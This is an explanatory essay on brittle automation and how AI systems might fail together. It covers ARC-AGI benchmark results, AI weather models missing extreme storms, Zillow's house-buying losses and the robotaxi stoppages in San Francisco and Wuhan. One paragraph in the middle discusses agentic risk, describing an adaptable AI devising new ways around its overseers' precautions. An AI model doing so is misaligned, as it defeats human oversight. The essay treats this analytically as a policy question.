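# Brittle automation as a source of catastrophe: how AI systems that cannot adapt might fail together

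## Learned skill, adaptability and the worry about brittle systems

Brittle automation performs well in the conditions its builders prepared it for and fails sharply outside them. Suppose a power cut has put out the traffic lights at a junction. A driver who has never met this before slows down, watches the other cars and edges across when her turn seems to have come. A car steered by a fixed program has rules for red, amber and green, and none of them applies. If its programmers did not think of dead lights, the car may stop and stay where it is, or it may carry on as though the junction had never had lights. One stopped car is a nuisance, but a city full of cars running the same program might all stop together. Something similar happened to robotaxis in San Francisco during a blackout in December 2025.

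It is an open question whether failures like this could ever add up to a catastrophe. The question matters for AI policy because one safety proposal is to limit AI systems to what they have already learned.

### Learned skill and adaptability

*Learned skill* is competence acquired in advance and applied to situations like those already met. *Adaptability* is the ability to work out a new response to a situation unlike those a system was built or trained for. The driver at the dark junction uses skill from years of practice to keep the car in its lane, while she uses adaptability to work out what to do about the lights. Psychologists make a closely related distinction between crystallized and fluid intelligence, which goes back to Raymond Cattell.

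In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the Google researcher François Chollet applied the distinction between learned skill and adaptability to AI because he thought the field was measuring the wrong one. Researchers judged their systems by skill at particular tasks, especially board games and video games. Chollet objected that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a given task by supplying enough built-in knowledge (its "priors") or training data (its "experience"), regardless of how well it can cope with a new task. A person who plays chess well must have had the general ability to learn it, since nobody is born knowing the game. A chess program's strength is evidence that its programmers have that ability, but it doesn't show whether the program could learn anything else.

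Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Over a stated range of tasks, a system counts as more intelligent if it manages harder generalisation or needs less prior knowledge and experience to do so. Two systems with identical scores on a task can differ enormously by this measure. He wrote that task performance is the right thing to measure when the whole aim is to handle the task as specified, but that it falls short when a system must deal with situations its creator did not plan for. His examples included fully self-driving cars. A merely skilled system and an adaptable one look much the same while conditions hold, so a good performance record gives little warning of brittleness.

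### How the ARC-AGI tests try to measure adaptability

Chollet's paper introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, and the puzzles are meant to require only knowledge close to what people are born with, so memorised answers should be little help. Most AI approaches scored below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests.

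Scores then climbed, which raised a doubt about the format. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the newest version, warns that even a carefully constructed set of fixed puzzles becomes open to overfitting once developers expand their training data to target it. A system can then do well through learned skill, because it has seen many similar puzzles. The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system under test receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions at each step. It gets no rules, list of objects or stated goal. It has to try things, see what changes, guess what counts as winning and revise the guess.

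The scoring rewards economy. For each level the score is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a cap at 1, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people who had never played the game. If that person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the AI scores 1% for the level, where a simple ratio would have given it 10%. Squaring makes it unprofitable to win by trying everything. A total of 100% means that the system finished every level of every game at least as economically as the human baseline.

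### The vocabulary of failure

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was built or trained for and those it now operates in. The dark junction is one example, and a new virus or a sudden change in what people buy would be others. *Brittleness* is a sharp loss of performance when conditions move outside the range the builders prepared the system for. The sharpness matters because people have time to notice when a system gets slightly worse as conditions get slightly stranger.

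The Decoder also reports an extreme case from tests run with Duke University. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a hand-crafted *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its moves. The model scored 97.1% on a game that was already known but 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the skill that people had built into the harness for one game did not carry over.

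*Correlated failure* means that several systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose two systems each fail on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both fail together on about one day in ten thousand. If the same weakness causes every failure in both, they fail together on one day in a hundred, and the second system is useless as a backup. *Tight coupling* means that one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can intervene. A factory with a month of parts in storage can keep running when a delivery is late, but one that receives its parts an hour before it needs them must stop if the delivery is more than an hour late.

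*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is the classic account of the effects of coupling. Perrow classified industrial systems by how complex the interactions between their parts are and how tightly the parts are coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. If the parts are also tightly coupled, Perrow argued, small failures will eventually combine into a large accident that no single part explains. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, a control room indicator led operators to think it had shut, and they cut back the emergency cooling that the reactor needed. Each of these problems was survivable alone. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were unavoidable in systems of this design, even if rare. Extra safety devices do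 not always help, because they add parts that can interact in new ways.

Not everyone accepts Perrow's claim that some accidents are unavoidable. Researchers at Berkeley started from his theory and studied organisations such as air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers, which run hazardous operations but have avoided the catastrophes his theory would suggest. These organisations have many trained people who can notice problems and improvise, which may matter for automation. Perrow's theory is also better at showing where accidents might happen than at estimating how likely they are.

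An event can reasonably be called a *catastrophe* if it kills thousands of people or more, or deprives a large population of an essential service (power, water, food, payments, hospital care) for weeks or longer. The threshold could be somewhat higher or lower, but streets blocked for an evening, or a market that plunges and recovers within hours, would fall well short of any sensible one.

### Acting and adapting

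A system has agency, in the sense that matters for safety, when it acts towards some end without a person approving each action. Adaptability is a different property, though discussions of AI often conflate the two. A trading program that sells whenever a price drops below a set level acts without approval, but it cannot work out a new response when the market does something its author never considered. A question-answering model may solve a problem quite unlike anything in its training data, but it only returns text, which has no further effect unless somebody acts on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of artificial general intelligence, notes that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals.

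The newest test, ARC-AGI-3, measures exploration, building a model of the environment, goal-setting, and planning with execution, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. A high score is thus evidence of some competence at acting, as well as adaptability, inside a game. It is not evidence that a system has aims of its own outside the game.

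*Agentic risk* is the danger that an AI system effectively pursues its own goals against human interests. People would resist such a system, so it would probably fail unless it could adapt to their countermeasures. This reasoning underlies *safety through incapacity*, the view that AI is safer when it lacks the abilities needed to cause deliberate, large-scale harm. A system that can only repeat learned skills cannot devise a new way around its overseers' precautions, so limiting adaptability would also limit agentic risk.

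The reverse worry is that the same limited system will fail when conditions change, as in a blackout, because it cannot work out a new response. If thousands of organisations depend on systems like it, those systems may all fail on the same day. The danger is *systemic fragility*, the tendency of a network of systems to turn a limited shock into widespread failure, and it can occur without any person or AI system having bad intentions.

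### Where AI stands

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose in steps during 2026, which does not fit the idea that a system either has adaptability or lacks it. Both positions are easiest to state in those terms. When the benchmark came out in March, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, while Zeng and colleagues later put the best verified launch figure at 0.51%. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%, and then Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September ARC Prize measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its standard harness.

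The same model scored 99.9% on a second harness. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while the second preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that it can reuse past work. OpenAI had already seen the size of this effect with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. With reasoning retained and long histories condensed, Sol solved all six. The test therefore measures the adaptability of a model together with its set-up, and a firm that installs a very adaptable model carelessly could end up with a rather brittle system.

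The newest reported score on ARC-AGI-3 is 100%, by GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), published a day later by the Brazilian site TecStudio, reports the score and says ARC Prize confirmed it. TecStudio does not state which harness produced the figure, so it would be a mistake to read it as a rise from 62.7%. It may be a rise of only 0.1 percentage points from September's 99.9%.

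These scores may not show how well a system handles surprises outside puzzle games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the possibility that the ARC tests measure aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle, and some evidence supports a milder form of that suspicion. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The model improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern is consistent with training on that genre of game, though The Decoder adds that his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used.

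Rob
ot tests give a rougher check of adaptability. In November 2026 the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid in scenes with unfamiliar layouts and lighting, after five practice runs per task. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100. All nine models earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. Grasping was the persistent difficulty, so part of the shortfall is probably due to clumsiness and poor control software rather than an inability to work out what to do.

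Even with a heavy discount for all this, a rise from under 1% to over 60% in six months is hard to explain by practice at puzzles alone. Frontier systems can adapt to some degree, but unevenly and at high cost. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% cost about $26,000 in computing. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, Laurente-Ticong reports, Astra took a median of 16.6 minutes and an average of $164 in AI processing per attempt to stand three bottles upright, and succeeded in five of ten attempts. Better control software cut those figures to 4 minutes and about $13, and all ten attempts succeeded. Costs are falling, but this kind of processing is still too slow or too expensive for a program that has to reprice a whole catalogue overnight or answer a market order within milliseconds.

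Much of the automation in use therefore still follows fixed rules or relies on frozen models, which developers train once on past data and then leave unchanged. A frozen model is not necessarily brittle. A large language model's internal settings stay the same throughout a game of ARC-AGI-3, but it adapts by reasoning about what it has seen since the game began. A small model that forecasts next week's demand from past sales does no such reasoning, so when customers change their habits, it keeps forecasting from the old ones.

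## How a single system fails when conditions change

Consider a sandwich shop in a railway station whose owner decides each morning how many sandwiches to make. Over the past year, between 1,000 and 2,000 passengers came through the station each day, and about one in ten bought a sandwich. A developer fits the simplest possible model to these records:

forecast = 0.1 × expected passengers

For a day with 1,500 passengers, the model predicts 150 sandwiches, and the shop sells about 150. The formula only restates a pattern that lasted for a year and contains no information about why people buy sandwiches. The program will keep applying it for as long as someone types in a passenger number.

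### A change in the inputs and a change in what they imply

Statisticians write P(x) for how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) for how likely each outcome is given the input. Here x is the number of passengers and y is the number of sandwiches sold. Either distribution can change without the other.

When P(x) changes, unfamiliar inputs do harm only where the learned rule differs from the true one. Suppose a football final brings 5,000 passengers. The model forecasts 500 sandwiches, but the shop's one till can serve at most 300 people a day, so the shop throws 200 away. The till always had this limit, but no day in the records was busy enough to reveal it. On a quiet holiday with 400 passengers, the model forecasts 40 sandwiches and is right, because one passenger in ten still buys one.

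Now suppose P(y|x) changes because a rival kiosk opens on the platform and takes half the customers. With 1,500 passengers, an ordinary number, the model still forecasts 150, but the shop sells 75.

The two changes call for different checks. If the program is set not to forecast outside the range of 1,000 to 2,000 passengers, it will flag the football crowd, along with some harmless days such as the holiday. It will not flag the kiosk, which someone can detect only by comparing forecasts with actual sales. A sandwich shop can do this the same evening, but a business that buys stock to sell next year may have to wait a year.

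The 2020 pandemic brought both changes at once. Passenger numbers at stations fell far below anything in recent records. Supermarkets faced the other change, as sales in a given week of March no longer matched those of earlier years because shoppers were stocking up on toilet paper and flour. Developers could retrain their models on the newest sales, but a few weeks of panic buying are a small and misleading sample. A model that projected those sales forward would order too much once shoppers' cupboards were full, and such errors can grow as they pass along a supply chain.

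### Carrying on wrongly and stopping

Neither the football final nor the kiosk makes the sandwich program crash. It prints a number in the usual format, and the number looks no less trustworthy than yesterday's. Its developer could instead have made it stop when something seemed wrong. Which is worse depends on roughly two quantities:

harm from carrying on ≈ harm per wrong decision × number of decisions before someone notices

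harm from stopping ≈ harm per hour without the service × hours until a fallback takes over

A *fallback* is whatever takes over when an automated system fails, such as a person, a simpler rule or a stored reserve. If a bank's loan-approval program stops, staff can read applications by hand and customers wait a few days. If the program keeps applying a rule that no longer holds, the bank may make bad loans for a year before enough borrowers default to reveal the problem. For a hospital ventilator, stopping is usually more dangerous than running with an error, because a patient may tolerate slightly wrong air pressure for some time but cannot wait an hour for a replacement machine.

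Carrying on is more dangerous than stopping when errors are hard to see and feedback is slow. The reverse is true when people need the service continuously and the fallback is slow or missing. Stopping also requires the system to detect that something is wrong, which the sandwich program cannot do in the kiosk case.

### Why a well-tuned system can be weak in rare cases

Better engineering sometimes creates these weaknesses instead of removing them. Carlson and Doyle argued in *Highly optimized tolerance* (1999) that systems which engineers or natural selection have tuned for high performance under familiar hazards tend to be extremely sensitive to hazards the design did not account for.

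Carlson and Doyle's companion letter illustrates the idea with a model forest on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. When a spark lands on a tree, that tree and every tree connected to it burn. The planner wants as many trees as possible to survive an average spark. Sparks are much more common in some places than in others, so the best plan puts firebreaks close together where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken stands where they are rare. In a forest planted this way, trees still cover over 90% of the grid after an average spark, whereas in a dense forest planted at random, one fire can burn nearly every tree.

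A simpler forest shows the cost. Suppose 1,000 trees stand half in the north and half in the south, and 98% of sparks fall in the north. The planner cuts the north into ten blocks of 50 trees and leaves the south as one block of 500. The average loss per spark is

0.98 × 50 + 0.02 × 500 = 59 trees.

Eleven equal blocks would lose about 91 trees per spark, so the tuned plan is better by a third. Then the climate changes and sparks fall evenly across the forest. The tuned plan now loses

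0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 500 = 275 trees

per spark, while the equal blocks still lose 91. The tuned plan has become three times worse than the crude one, although the forest itself is the same as before.

Carlson and Doyle also found that a single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire through into the next stand. A planner can guard against such flaws, but only by giving up some timber in ordinary years. They stressed that their forest was not a realistic model of any particular system. Still, the reasoning applies fairly directly to machine learning. Training usually reduces the average error over past cases, and a situation that made up one case in ten thousand hardly affects that average. This is a reason to expect brittleness in rare cases, but we can't infer from it how severe the brittleness will be.

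### Equal test scores, different failures

Developers normally test a model on past cases that they kept out of training. Several quite different models can get the same score on such a test. Suppose each train arriving at the sandwich shop's station carried about 100 passengers throughout the past year. Then "0.1 × passengers" and "10 × trains" give the same sandwich forecasts and the same test score. During a tourist slump, 15 trains arrive carrying a total of only 300 people. The passenger model forecasts 30 sandwiches and the train model forecasts 150. Developers cannot tell from the past year's records which model to prefer.

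In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The researchers varied arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed that sets a model's starting values, and compared models that scored equally well on ordinary tests. They then ran stress tests, which measure how models behave under particular changes in conditions. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, they found models that matched on the ordinary test but differed on the stress tests.

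D'Amour and colleagues distinguished underspecification from cases where the wrong rule improves a model's score on the training data. One skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict cancer in those images, so any model with the best possible score would have used it. When a problem is underspecified, a sounder model with an equally good score is available, but the training process has no way to select it.

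The models of 2020 were small by present standards, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is today. It recommended testing directly for the behaviour a system will need. Such tests help with changes somebody has thought of, such as half-empty trains, but much less with unforeseen ones.

### A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

It is usually hard to tell whether a system failed because the situation was new to it. An experiment in weather forecasting came close to isolating that cause. Conventional forecasting programs solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, while AI weather models learn from decades of records how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI model could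 forecast a storm stronger than any it had learned from.

Researchers trained several versions of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on global weather from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data. For another, they removed every sample containing a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above, a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data but kept all the strong cyclones. For two more versions, they removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different random starting values, giving 25 models, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

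Hurricane Lee, in 2023, is a typical case. Its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. The air pressure at a cyclone's centre falls as the storm strengthens, and the researchers counted a storm as Category 5 if that pressure went below 970 hectopascals. In almost all forecasts from the full and control versions, the pressure fell below that level, though about a day late. The version without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly strengthen again, and its forecast pressure stayed above 980 for all five days. Anyone relying on it would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

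The same thing happened across the 20 storms. Even when the forecast started from a cyclone that was already very strong, this version predicted that the cyclone would weaken towards the range in the training data. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was wrong. This version scored about as well as the others on everyday weather and weak cyclones, so routine evaluation would not have exposed the defect. Because the control version did well with equally little data, the missing storms must account for the failure.

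The versions trained without strong cyclones from just one basin did much better. They forecast that storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals, and for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms their forecasts were about as good as the full version's. FourCastNet could evidently apply what it had learned from strong cyclones in one ocean to another, but it could not infer from weak cyclones how strong ones behave. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, which remained in every training set, did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them.

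Sun and colleagues studied only one model and one kind of extreme weather. They expected other AI weather models to share the limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but described this as speculation.

### Forecasting record weather

Later studies have tested newer models on real records, and their results disagree. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI models with the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which is based on physics. It tested them on heat, cold and wind more extreme than anything recorded at the same place and time of year between 1979 and 2017. Most of the AI models were more accurate on average, but the physics-based forecast was more accurate for the record-breaking events at nearly all forecast ranges.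 The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather broke the record, as though their forecasts were capped at each place. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, which matters for correlated failure.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that this comparison was unfair. The AI models compared give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39°C, which will miss a record of 42°C even if the model has the odds exactly right. A single run of a physics-based model instead produces one possible outcome, so it may predict the record.

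They argue that it is fairer to compare *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. For heat over land in 2022, two AI ensembles beat the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for the other AI system. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to a similar level, but the AI systems remained more accurate on broader measures.

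The result covers one year and one variable, and it depends partly on which reconstruction of the actual weather is used as the reference. With one widely used alternative, the AI advantage was inconsistent. The AI ensembles again did better when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. They missed 50–52% of station records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

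This objection probably explains much of what Zhang and colleagues found on heat. It cannot explain the cyclone experiment, in which every version of FourCastNet had the same training objective and only the versions trained without strong storms got worse. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out the possibility that models are weak outside their training data. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be unremarkable in Madrid, so a model can do well on local records without facing conditions that are absent from its training data.

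Dubai's flood of April 2024 fits this explanation. Rainfall around the city reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours, while the training data's maximum for the area was 33. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, report that two of three AI models forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, while the third forecast less than 33. Similar storms elsewhere in the northern hemisphere had brought as much rain or more. The researchers found signs that the two successful models had learned from those storms, and no evidence that they had extrapolated from Dubai's weaker ones. This is less conclusive than the cyclone experiment because the researchers did not retrain the models from scratch without the distant storms.

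AI models often forecast cyclones well, but can do worse when a storm is unusually strong or takes an unusual path. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 forecast the positions of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than the European Centre's ensemble, but tended to underestimate the strongest winds. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns.

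Some of this is fixable. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a system with a dedicated cyclone database added to its training data predicts storm strength better than specialised regional models do. More examples of strong storms evidently help. It is still unclear how the system would handle a storm stronger than any in the database, though forecasters can compare its predictions with those of physics-based models.

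### Zillow's house-buying programme

In 2018 the American property company Zillow started a programme called Zillow Offers, through which it bought houses directly from their owners, renovated them and sold them on. To set a purchase price, it had to estimate what a house would sell for when it was ready. Zillow had to wait months to learn whether an estimate was right, whereas a weather forecaster can check a forecast within days.

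Zillow Group (2021) announced with its third-quarter results that it would close its home-buying programme. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Michigan Public (2021) reported that the programme had lost about $304 million that quarter because Zillow had paid more for houses than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow had bought 9,680 houses during the quarter and sold 3,032.

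House prices had risen very fast during the pandemic. A model fitted to such a period may learn that a recent rise predicts a further rise, and that relation can weaken without any single house looking unusual. If this is what happened, it was a change in P(y|x), like the rival kiosk. Barton's statement is compatible with this, but also with prices being too noisy to predict months ahead, in which case no model would have done much better.

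A rough calculation helps separate the model's error from management's decision to buy so many houses. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. If the whole loss fell on the houses bought that quarter, Zillow lost about $31,000 per house, or 8% of the price. An error of that size is not absurd for a forecast several months ahead. With the same error on a tenth as many houses, Zillow would have lost about $30 million, a tenth of the actual loss.

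Management chose how many houses to buy and how much margin for error to leave in each offer. That margin needs to be larger than the model's average error would suggest. If the model offers $380,000 for one house and $420,000 for another, and each is worth $400,000, its offers are right on average, but the first owner is likely to refuse and the second to accept. A buyer who makes thousands of such offers will tend to buy the houses the model overvalues.

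Renovation delays also made forecasting harder, because the longer a house waited for a builder, the further ahead Zillow had to predict its price. Zillow blamed a renovation backlog when it paused new purchases in October. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* puts the forecasting horizon at more than six months, and lists the amount of capital the business required as a second reason for closing it. At the third-quarter pace, Zillow would buy about 19,000 houses in six months, so it could accumulate many before sales showed how wrong the prices were.

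It is not possible to divide the blame exactly from the published figures, and an executive has some reason to attribute a loss to an unpredictable market. But it seems that the forecasting error made the houses unprofitable, and that buying so many so quickly made the loss large enough to close the business. Managers could at least stop buying once they recognised the problem. The harm fell mainly on shareholders and on Zillow's staff, a quarter of whom were to lose their jobs.

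## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

Large numbers of robotaxis stopped together twice within four months. The first fleet belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and the second to the Chinese technology company Baidu.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at about 1:09 p.m. and peaked roughly two hours later, according to CBT News, with about 130,000 customers without power. Many traffic lights also went out.

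Waymo designed its cars to treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. these requests began to arrive much faster than usual. Waymo gave no reason for the increase, but the sun sets at about that time in December, which may have made the junctions harder to judge. The remote staff fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions for answers. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to depots.

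By then the cars were holding up emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the agency and the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes three cases. Firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car to let other crews in. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car fully blocked Grant Avenue while a fire crew was heading to a nearby fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services about that car at 5:43 p.m., and one was still on hold ten minutes later.

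### 7,000 crossings and 1,593 stops

Three days after the blackout, Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. But SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

The figure of 1,500 counts stops, not cars. Waymo reported in its filing that 829 cars spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, so at most 63 ended in manual retrieval. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that nobody can be sure whether a car needed help without reviewing each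 stop.

The two figures are compatible, because even if all 1,593 stops happened at dark signals, there were more than four crossings for every stop. But a car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then crossed would presumably count among the 7,000 successes, so that total is a poor measure of how much traffic the cars held up. A better measure would be the length of the stops, which Waymo's representatives declined to disclose when city supervisors asked at a hearing in March 2026.

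### Why the fallback failed

The remote staff were the cars' fallback. Whether they can keep up depends on two quantities:

requests per hour = cars × dark junctions per car per hour × share of junctions where a car asks

capacity per hour = operators × requests each operator can clear per hour

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has ten operators, and each request for help takes an operator two minutes, so together they can handle 300 an hour. On an ordinary day, each car needs help about once every five hours, so the fleet makes about 200 requests an hour. The causes are unrelated (a badly parked lorry in one street, roadworks in another), so the hourly total stays close to 200 and hardly ever gets near 300. The company could run like this for years and conclude that it had enough operators.

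Then the power fails. Each car meets six dark junctions an hour and asks for confirmation at 20% of them:

1,000 × 6 × 0.2 = 1,200 requests per hour

The operators can still clear only 300 requests an hour, so at first the backlog grows by 15 cars a minute. About half the fleet would be stuck within the first hour. The growth slows because a waiting car reaches no new junctions and so makes no new requests. It stops when only 250 cars are moving, because at 1.2 requests an hour each, they make only as many requests as the operators can clear. The other 750 cars stand at junctions, each waiting two and a half hours for an answer.

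The company could avoid this with 40 operators, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. It could also reduce the share of junctions where cars request help to below 5%, so that ten operators could handle the requests.

Waymo's actual staffing was probably higher than in this example. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all 70 had been free to help San Francisco and had needed two minutes per request, they could have cleared 2,100 requests an hour. A backlog still formed, so the requests must have come faster or taken longer than in the example, or many agents must have been busy elsewhere or not yet hired. Waymo has not published the numbers that would show which of these explanations is correct.

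In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested soon after the event that a badly managed queue could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If operators answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer. Smith also pointed out that cars could get no remote help if the blackout had cut their wireless connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that cellular networks went down, but Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog of requests.

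The other fallbacks were also overloaded. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo later told the supervisors that the surge in remote requests had slowed the hotline too. When nobody answered, firefighters and police officers could move the cars themselves, but the fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day. The city recorded more robotaxi incidents between 6 and 8 p.m. than at any other time. Waymo had suspended its service by then, but that did not by itself clear the cars already in the road.

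Dispatchers had already had trouble with the same hotline during an emergency on 8 June 2025. They called it five times, for 38 minutes in total, and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic officer in an online video said at least 100 cars had stopped. Police said nobody was hurt, though some videos showed that other vehicles had run into the back of stopped robotaxis.

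For *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. A trip that should have taken 20 minutes took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. After half an hour, a recorded message mentioned a "network issue". In 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another passenger said that the system cut off his calls each time he pressed the emergency button, and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

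Baidu had still not published the cause by September, as FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted, although a city transport official had promised in April that the findings would be public. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping at once suggested a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system more than a fault in the driving software. An unnamed industry insider thought that something unexpected had triggered the cars' safety self-check, which then stopped them by design. Both could be right, since a lost connection might trigger such a check, but neither had the results of an investigation to rely on.

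In April, three Chinese national agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review the vehicles' safety, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The authorities also stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, so no company could add cars or expand to another city. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that the national review ended in late June and that some cities then began to grant licences again. Baidu's service in Wuhan closed, but by early August people could order its cars again in three districts, mostly on quieter roads outside the centre. Waymo, by contrast, had resumed service in San Francisco the day after the blackout.

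### Poor adaptability or a broken shared part

Waymo's cars in San Francisco had a rule for dark traffic signals and mostly applied it correctly, but they seem to have been worse at taking the wider outage into account. A human driver who has just crossed five dark junctions knows that the power is out and doesn't need anyone's permission to cross the sixth, whereas the cars could still request permission at each junction as though its signal had failed in isolation. Waymo said it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and that they had worked during smaller outages.

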